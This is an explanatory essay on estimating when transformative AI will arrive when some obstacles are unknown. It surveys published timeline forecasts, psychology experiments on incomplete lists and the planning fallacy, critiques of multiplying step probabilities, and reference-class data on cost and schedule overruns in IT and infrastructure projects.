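# Estimating Time to Transformative AI When the Remaining Obstacles Are Unknown

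## What is being estimated and where unseen obstacles enter

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that affects the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers, investors and governments try to estimate when it will arrive, and people in the field call these estimates "AI timelines". Because nobody has built such a system, every forecaster works from an incomplete list of what remains to be done. Similarly, construction and software projects often run late because of problems that nobody had put in the plan. A forecaster can add time for such problems, but one who adds too much will be unprepared if the technology comes early.

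### The endpoint

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, traces this definition to Holden Karnofsky in 2016 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A change that large has no clear date, and historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began, so forecasters use a more testable endpoint instead.

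One such endpoint is the full automation of remote work, meaning that AI can do the jobs people now do from home. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, uses it in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He estimates that wages for such work total roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, which gives him a level of AI revenue to watch for.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, prefers endpoints inside the AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a higher bar. A company with a SAR would rather lose all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating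 AI (TED-AI) is a still higher bar, requiring an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Many other forecasters use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled meaning. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses one of the stricter definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of them will vote that such a system exists.

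The choice of endpoint determines which obstacles matter. High running costs could delay LEAP's AGI for years while barely changing the date of a SAR, which only one rich company needs to operate. Neither endpoint requires hospitals, courts or factories to have changed. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. They note that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a forecaster who uses the date of a SAR to predict transformative AI leaves out the obstacles to deployment and social transformation.

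The wording of the question alone can shift the estimated date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Dates as probabilities

A forecaster who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive can spread probability over many years, and may put some on "never". The median of this probability distribution is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance to the date by which they give it a 90% chance, which leaves a 20% chance that the truth lies outside the interval.

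In the August 2026 forecasts for an Automated Coder, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, a median of November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's corresponding dates were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Eli Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The 10% dates fall within five months of each other, while the 90% dates span about forty years. An Automated Coder cannot arrive earlier than now, but an obstacle can delay it for decades, so uncertainty about obstacles mostly extends the late side of the distribution. Allowing for unlisted obstacles may therefore move the median only a little but make the 90% date much later.

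That is one reason to distrust a single-year forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at the level of top experts. Its most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an interval of 3 to 100 years.

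### How far current forecasts differ

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's newest dates. Other forecasters gave theirs in conversation or on a forecasting site. Erdil's latest figure appears in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The figure from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, appears in another episode, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the forecast of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reports that of his co-founder Shane Legg. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (80,000 Hours) gives the average forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions from the public.

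| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Endpoint | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, absent a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, in Digg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028; provisionally 65% |
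| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI on four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045; about 30% within ten years |
| LEAP superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
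| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of this spread exists because the forecasts answer different questions. LEAP's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance attached to 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance by that year, so the typical expert reaches even odds between 2050 and 2065. The AI Futures Project and Christiano leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, and with it a class of political obstacles. Some of the spread also comes from timing, because LEAP's experts answered about six months before the evidence on AI-assisted research that moved the AI Futures Project's forecast to 2027.

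Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier. If "full automation" still means what he meant in 2025, his median date for it moved about five years earlier in nineteen months. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that software research alone would set off a tenfold acceleration of algorithmic progress within the next decade. He now gives a 10–20% chance of a similar feedback loop within three years.

Forecasters disagree even when they use the same endpoint. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a SAR and puts the probability that one arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both have seen much the same evidence, but they disagree about what obstacles could remain,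 especially whether a fixed stock of computing power would hold back a research effort with unlimited AI labour.

### Three kinds of obstacle

An obstacle here is anything that someone must spend time overcoming before the endpoint. Forecasters have identified some obstacles and estimated their size. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of twenty times. His method tracks the speed-up minus one, which must grow from 1 to 19, or a little over four doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months and ends in May 2028. The inputs are rough. An internal survey at Anthropic put the present speed-up at four times, while an experiment by the evaluation group METR found 1.04 to 1.2 times, a result METR itself considers too low. But the obstacle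 is measured in a defined unit, so anyone who disputes the date can say which number they would change.

Forecasters know of other obstacles but can't say how large they are. Kokotajlo named continual learning (continuing to learn from experience after training) and data efficiency (learning from few examples) in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He thought there had been some progress on both but could not tell how much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. No one can count the doublings between a current model and one that learns a job the way a new employee does. The gap might close with the next training method or take fifteen years to close, so forecasters have to guess.

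Unlisted obstacles are real obstacles missing from the forecaster's list when the forecast is made. Nobody can name a current one without adding it to the list, but old forecasts provide examples. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, based on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. That figure measures the computation needed to run a mind and leaves out the large amount needed to train one. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used training computation instead. By then, Moravec had moved his own date to 2040.

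Mistakes in a forecaster's model can shift the date in the same way. The AI Futures Project's model of April 2025 gave a date of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", the forerunner of the Automated Coder. Lifland distrusted the model and moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown unknowns. By December 2025 the group had reworked how it modeled AI speeding up research, and its median for full coding automation was three to five years later. Lifland was glad he had made the allowance and added another to the new model's forecast, mainly for unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages. This moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues expected a SAR in 2027. A SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so if they are right, neither allowance was needed.

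### Four routes to a date

Forecasters reach a date by counting the remaining steps, extrapolating a trend, consulting base rates or asking experts. Across these methods, they can take an inside view or an outside view. In the inside view, they start from the details of the case, such as the state of the research and the supply of chips. In the outside view, they set those details aside and look at how similar cases turned out.

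People who rely on the inside view for their own projects tend to fall into the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in the 1970s. They underestimate how long their plan will take even when they know that similar plans ran late. A family renovating its kitchen may know that every neighbour's renovation overran and still expect its own to finish on time. AI company leaders are exposed to this bias when they forecast their own products. Outside forecasters have no attachment to a plan of their own, but their list of obstacles can be just as incomplete. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate how long progress will take. Over the past 18 months, most expected slower AI progress than occurred, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

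Counting steps is the method most vulnerable to omissions. The forecaster lists what must happen, gives each step a probability of success by some year, and multiplies the probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each leave about an 11% chance that all succeed, and including an omitted eleventh step, also at 80%, would lower that to under 9%. If the forecaster estimates how long each step takes instead, the effect of an omission depends on the order of the steps. A forgotten two-year step delays the outcome by two years if it must wait for the others, but may add no delay if people can work on it at the same time.

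Extrapolating a trend handles ordinary surprises better. Past researchers also ran into unforeseen problems, and the trend's slope already reflects the time they lost, so adding a separate allowance for similar problems would count that delay twice. Unseen obstacles can still make the forecast wrong in two ways. First, a new kind of obstacle may slow the trend. Erdil found that NVIDIA's revenue would reach his threshold for remote work in seven to eight years if it kept growing at a constant rate, but he recalls that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and that this growth then slowed tenfold. Second, an obstacle may lie between the measured quantity and the endpoint, where the trend would not show it. One popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Lifland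 and colleagues concede that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

Base rates account for unlisted obstacles automatically. If comparable projects took twice as long as first planned, that ratio includes the delays from every problem their planners failed to foresee, so the forecaster need not name them. The difficulty is deciding which projects are comparable. Sarma and colleagues consider AGI unprecedented and historical analogies of limited value. A reference class made up only of finished projects also omits those that an obstacle stopped permanently.

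Experts usually don't say how much time their estimates allow for unseen obstacles. A panellist who answers "2050" may have added ten years for them or none, so a reader who adds ten more can't tell whether he is correcting the estimate or counting the same delay twice. Lifland avoids this problem by publishing the model's date beside his own adjusted one, which lets readers replace his allowance with their own.

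## Listing the remaining steps and checking what the list leaves out

A forecaster who counts steps needs a list that other people can check. Each entry needs a milestone, an event that two people would both recognise. "Continual learning" alone is too vague, because they could look at the same AI system and disagree about whether it has that ability. The milestone might be an AI agent that improves as much over six months in an ordinary office job as a new employee does. Each entry should also include the earlier steps it depends on and a range of years for the remaining work.

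How much a delay matters depends on which steps must wait for others. Suppose a SAR requires AI that can finish month-long coding projects (two years away), AI that learns on the job (three years away) and AI with good judgment about which experiments to run. Suppose also that work on judgment takes two years and can't start until the other two steps are complete. Coding and learning can proceed at the same time, so the total is five years rather than seven. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. Here it is learning followed by judgment, so an extra year on learning would delay the SAR by a year, but an extra year on coding would not delay it.

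Steps that run in parallel can still add delay, because all of them must finish. If two independent steps are each equally likely to take two years or four, each takes three years on average. But both finish within two years only a quarter of the time, so the average wait for the pair is 3.5 years. For four such steps, it is almost 3.9 years. A forecaster who uses only the average time for each step will get a date that is too early, even if every average is correct.

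People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. Between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside those ranges. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none did. The engineers at least knew which quantity they were estimating, whereas a forecaster gives no range at all to a step missing from the list.

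### Experiments with incomplete lists

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such omissions. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a branch for "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw versions without three of the six named branches. Everyone divided 100 failed starts among the branches they saw. The researchers told them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

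Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only twice 7.8% there, and gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Their answers depended heavily on what someone else had chosen to list, although a comparison between two sets of guesses can't establish that 46.8% was correct. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all, which is closer to the forecaster's problem.

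Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A later comparison, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully.

One innocent explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives, that the missing causes don't come to mind and that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. They concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that unclear categories add to the error.

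Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital physicians at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16% on the longer list.

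Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of "support", which is the strength of the evidence a person perceives for it. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the formula for the judged probability of A against B:

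P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. Listing the contents of a broad category usually increases its support. Suppose the obstacles on a forecaster's list have a total support of 6, and the missing ones would have a total support of 4 if each were named. The missing obstacles should then get 40% of the probability. If the forecaster lumps them together as "anything else" and so gives them only half that support, their share falls to 2 / (6 + 2), or 25%.

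The discount can grow as the evidence for the named possibilities gets stronger. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment in which people judged how likely each of five murder suspects was to be guilty, when only one could be. The probabilities added up to more than 100%, and the excess was larger when participants had read more incriminating evidence about all five. Similarly, a forecaster with excellent data on chip supply may find it easy to neglect everything else.

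Support theory has exceptions. It predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities will add up to 100%, and in one of Redelmeier and colleagues' tests they came to 99%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%. Naming examples can also lower the judged probability. In a 2004 experiment by Steven Sloman and colleagues, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "disease". The unusual examples apparently drew attention away from more common causes such as cancer.

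### Whether itemising improves time estimates

These experiments measured probabilities, but a forecaster also needs durations. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in their final semester at the University of Waterloo when they would submit their honours theses. On average, they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted. These averages exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

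The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, still a week too short, and fewer than half the students finished by the date they gave. Imagining the worst in general terms therefore did not make them allow enough time. Their predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). In a later experiment, the optimism disappeared when the researchers told people to relate their prediction to how long similar tasks had taken them before.

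In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tried a different remedy, having people itemise the task before estimating. In one experiment, people estimated how long their Christmas shopping would take, and those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer estimates. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, summarises their work as showing that itemising also reduces the planning fallacy. The proposed mechanism, which is also behind the fault-tree results, is that people don't think of enough parts of the task until something prompts them.

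Later work found that the result depends on which parts the question lists. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 Italian students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Estimates were shorter when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which are quick, than when it mentioned no details. Mentioning special phonetic characters, which are slow to insert, made estimates longer. In another experiment, people estimated how long it would take to get ready for a date. They gave longer estimates if the question mentioned an early step (taking off jogging clothes) than if it mentioned a late one (putting on the chosen outfit). Listing parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

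Two smaller pieces of work also cast doubt on itemising. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, had online workers itemise a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that itemising lengthens estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which people attribute to chance. Much of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing how something works. For example, nobody knows whether continual learning needs a new idea, but the answer depends little on chance. If Carney's result holds up, itemising may improve AI forecasts less than it improved estimates for Christmas shopping.

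A longer list is therefore useful only if it includes slow steps that the forecaster had missed. A forecaster who lists twenty minor engineering tasks could conclude that the remaining work is easy and still overlook a research problem that could add a decade.

### When multiplying steps gives too low a probability

A long list can also push a forecast too far in the other direction. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, defines "transformative AGI" as AI that performs nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already in use at scale. It divides the path to such AI into ten steps and estimates the probability of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

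| Step | Probability, given earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI that learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
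| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The contest's judges had put the probability at between about 10% and 45%. Most of the numbers in the table don't look extreme, and five of the ten are 70% or higher, but ten steps need a geometric mean of about 93% to reach 50% overall. Someone much more optimistic might give the five technical steps 80%, 70%, 50%, 80% and 70%, and the five derailments 85%, 95%, 85%, 95% and 97%, and the product would still be just under 10%.

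The figure is low partly because the endpoint is so demanding. A SAR does not need robots, a running cost below $25 an hour or a huge expansion of chip production. Deleting those three steps and keeping all the other numbers raises the result from 0.4% to about 9%. It is therefore a mistake to quote the 0.4% as the probability of "AGI" in a weaker sense.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a "multiple-stage fallacy" in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and gets a tiny number. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, and so a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. A single surprise can't refute a 2% forecast, but Yudkowsky objects to the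 method. He argues that people don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier stages succeed, ignore other routes to the same outcome, and are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain.

Correlation between steps can have a very large effect on the estimate. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Now suppose instead that AI research is equally likely to be easier or harder than it looks, and that each step has a 90% chance of success if it is easier and a 10% chance if it is harder. Each step taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all five succeed is about 30%. The correct probabilities to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, because each success is evidence that research is easier. A forecaster who enters 50% for all five steps has not conditioned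 on the earlier ones, even if the estimates are labeled as conditional.

The list may also leave out other routes to the endpoint. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 40% to AGI that learns faster than humans, partly because people need years of practice to learn many skills. But a company might train one AI slowly and then copy it a million times, whereas each surgeon has to be trained separately. Suppose each of the five technical steps has an alternative with a 30% chance of working if the original fails. The 40% then becomes 58%, the other four probabilities rise in the same way, and the final estimate goes from 0.4% to about 2.9%.

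If someone is reluctant to give any step a high probability, their estimate depends on how many steps they divide the path into. A person who never goes above 90% for a step can give at most 59% to a path with five steps, 35% to the same path divided into ten, and 12% if it is divided into twenty. An optimist can raise the estimate by listing alternative routes instead. Ten independent routes to AGI, each given at least a 5% chance, imply at least a 40% chance that one or more will succeed.

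Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated much of this. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two errors to look for, neglecting parallel routes and conditioning too little. On parallel routes, they reply that their steps are generic and do not depend on any particular algorithm. On conditioning, they say they assume much faster construction of chip factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect. They add that success can also make later steps less likely. They expect an approaching AGI to frighten governments into regulating it and rival powers into war, so their figures for those two steps are lower than they would be in a world without AGI.

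That last argument is a good one, and critics who assume that correlation always raises the product overlook it. The conditioning is less convincing for running costs, the step with the lowest estimate. That estimate is already conditional on AGI algorithms and faster-than-human learning, yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will greatly speed up hardware progress, because semiconductor physics limits energy efficiency. Physics does limit chips, but we can infer much less from it about how efficient the software could become. Raising that single step from 16% to 80% would bring the total to 2%. Reaching the judges' range would take several such changes, so a critic has to dispute specific numbers and can't simply call the method a fallacy.

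Together, the five derailments imply a 62% chance that regulation, caution by AI itself, war, disease or depression prevents transformative AGI by 2043. If support theory is right, people asked a single question about "any derailment" would tend to give a lower figure. Listing the risks separately may make people count ones they would have overlooked, or it may make them exaggerate five vivid ones. Experiments on how people judge probabilities can't settle which, so each risk needs evidence of its own.

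### Practical checks

One way to find missing steps is a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised for project teams. The team assumes that the plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. A forecaster who expects a SAR in 2030 would imagine that it is 2040 and no SAR exists, and explain why. The explanations should be specific enough to become list entries with their own milestones, since the example of the thesis students shows that vaguely imagining "everything went badly" achieves little.

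A premortem can also make an unlikely obstacle seem likely. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing a remote danger makes it easier to imagine and so raises its perceived risk, whatever the evidence. They cite the early debate over genetic engineering, in which scientists raised hypothetical hazards that soon alarmed the public. A forecaster can balance the exercise by also imagining that a SAR arrived in two years and explaining which listed steps turned out to be unnecessary. This is a way to look for the alternative routes that multiplication tends to leave out.

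Another check is to have two people write lists separately and compare them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same arithmetic works here. If one person lists 12 obstacles, another lists 10 and they share 8, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The two lists contain 14 different obstacles, so perhaps one is missing. If they share only 4, the estimated total is 30, and about 12 obstacles are on neither list.

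The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every obstacle is equally easy to notice. Two AI researchers who read the same papers will share many entries and overlook the same things, so it is best to treat the estimate as a minimum. A chip engineer and an economist would make a better pair than two people from the same laboratory. Someone could also compare their list with the AI Futures Project's list of gaps for "AI 2027", which would be more useful if they wrote their own before reading it.

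Finally, someone who did not write the list should review it. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advises asking experienced outsiders, who are often less optimistic and more accurate than the people carrying out a plan. Buehler and colleagues found that observers predicting when someone would finish a task relied more on that person's past record than the person did. But those observers *overestimated* the time, so an outsider's later date isn't necessarily more accurate. The reviewer can help more by checking whether two entries describe the same obstacle, whether work on one could start before another is complete, and whether each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, so if an AI list had six entries about algorithms and one called "politics", the reviewer would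 start by splitting "politics" into more specific entries.

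## Using the overrun records of large projects

Even a carefully checked list will leave out some obstacles. Reference-class forecasting is a formal way of using base rates to allow for them. It adjusts a project's estimate by how far similar projects' final costs or completion dates differed from their planners' estimates.

Daniel Kahneman saw the difference such records can make while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the team members' estimates of the time they still needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams at the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also judged his own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools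 rarely used the curriculum. The expert already knew about the other teams when he made his first estimate, but he had not thought to use that knowledge.

### The procedure

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) sets out a five-step procedure, republished in 1979. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, works out their average outcome and spread, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past, and moves the estimate towards the class average, going further if past estimates were poor predictors.

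Suppose projects of some kind take 30 months on average and a manager expects hers to take 12. If the correlation between managers' estimates and actual durations is 0.4, and both vary by about the same amount, the corrected estimate is 30 + 0.4 × (12 − 30), or 22.8 months. If managers' estimates had no predictive value, the corrected estimate would be 30 months.

Kahneman and Tversky say that adding time for slippage rarely works, because people stay too close to their original estimate. They suggest asking what percentage over budget a project will go, rather than what it will cost. This question makes people think of other projects, and lets them compare projects as different as a tram line and a computer system, since the planners of both may be unrealistic. Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically tested any of this advice when they wrote the report.

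Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for public works. The planner chooses a class of past projects large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, obtains the distribution of their estimation errors, and places the new project in it. The planner then adds an "uplift" to the estimate, a percentage that depends on how much risk of an overrun the client will accept. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport adopted uplifts that Flyvbjerg had developed with the consultancy Cowi.

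| Project type | Completed projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The first recorded use was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament and applied the rail uplifts to the base cost instead. It calculated that the budget had to be £357 million to limit the risk of overrun to 50% (a 40% uplift) and £400 million to limit it to 20% (a 57% uplift). Limiting the risk to 10% takes a 68% uplift, which would have meant about £428 million. The promoters had added less than the uplift for a 50% risk, so judging by other rail projects,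 an overrun was more likely than not.

Arup reached that conclusion without naming anything that would go wrong, because the rail uplifts already include the cost of every surprise in the 46 earlier projects. But Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent.

### Costs and delays in IT projects

Software is closer to AI than tram lines are, and Flyvbjerg's research group has also collected records of IT projects. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) studied the public sector. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) used a slightly larger sample. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) has the largest sample, of projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. The samples probably overlap, so the three papers' findings aren't independent.

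| Source | Sample | Cost | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | 1,355 public IT projects | Typical project on budget; 18% were more than 25% over, typically by 130% | Typical project 24% late; the 18% with large cost overruns typically 41% late |
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 IT projects | Average 27% over; one in six averaged 200% over | The same one in six averaged almost 70% late |
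| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 5,392 IT projects, of which 4,677 had cost ratios | Median on budget; average 80% over | Extreme delays rarer than extreme costs, in 962 projects |

The worst sixth of the 1,471 projects cost three times their budgets on average but took only about 1.7 times as long as planned. People often quote cost overruns as if they were delays, which in this case would mean reporting a 200% delay instead of one of about 70%. One possible reason costs overran more than schedules is that managers can spend more money to protect a deadline.

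Other records of delay vary widely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 106 software projects at one company. Those projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst took 6.7 times as long. Three other studies in their review found average delays of 22% to 23%. Outside IT, a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues in *Reference class forecasting* gives average delays of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power.

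### What a power law implies for the average

The IT cost data have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law describes this tail well. They fitted it to projects that cost more than twice their estimates. If x is actual cost divided by estimated cost, the chance that one of these projects exceeds x is

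P(X > x) = (x / 2)^−(α − 1)

where α, the exponent, is about 2.3. A lower α means a fatter tail. With α at 2.3, about 41% of the projects that cost more than double their estimates cost more than four times as much, and 5% cost more than twenty times as much.

The average cost ratio in this tail is 2(α − 1) / (α − 2), which is 8.7 when α is 2.3, 22 when α is 2.1, and infinite when α is 2 or less. A small error in the exponent can therefore change the average greatly. When the researchers re-estimated α from thousands of random resamples of the data, the estimates averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so a value near 2 is hard to exclude. In part of the upper tail, their best estimate fell below 2. They conclude that no one can calculate an average cost overrun for IT projects.

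The 4,677 projects had an average overrun of 80%, but if the underlying average is infinite, this figure would never settle as the sample grew, because a new extreme case would eventually pull it up again. The largest overrun was in a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That project alone adds about six percentage points to the average. Real sponsors run out of money or patience, so no project can have an infinite expected cost, but the average is still a poor guide. Medians and percentiles are more stable.

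Delays are less extreme than cost overruns. For schedules the exponent is 3.3, high enough for both the average and the variance to be finite. Each time the ratio doubles, about a fifth of the projects in the schedule tail remain, compared with two-fifths in the cost tail. Of the projects that ran at least 8% late, about a quarter took more than twice as long as planned, and fewer than 1% took more than ten times as long. IT records therefore give little support to the idea that software schedules have no meaningful average.

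Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that cost overruns have a fat tail because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. One component overran by a random amount, and the overrun spread to every component that depended on it. The totals followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5. But they had given one component 75 dependants and another 25, while about half had none. The simulation therefore shows only that a few heavily connected parts could produce such a tail. In an AI forecast, a missing idea that several other steps depend on would be such a component.

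The sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are. The researchers asked 367 firms for data and only 29 agreed, and firms that keep good records may also manage projects well. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which made up 40% of the reference class described by Kahneman's expert.

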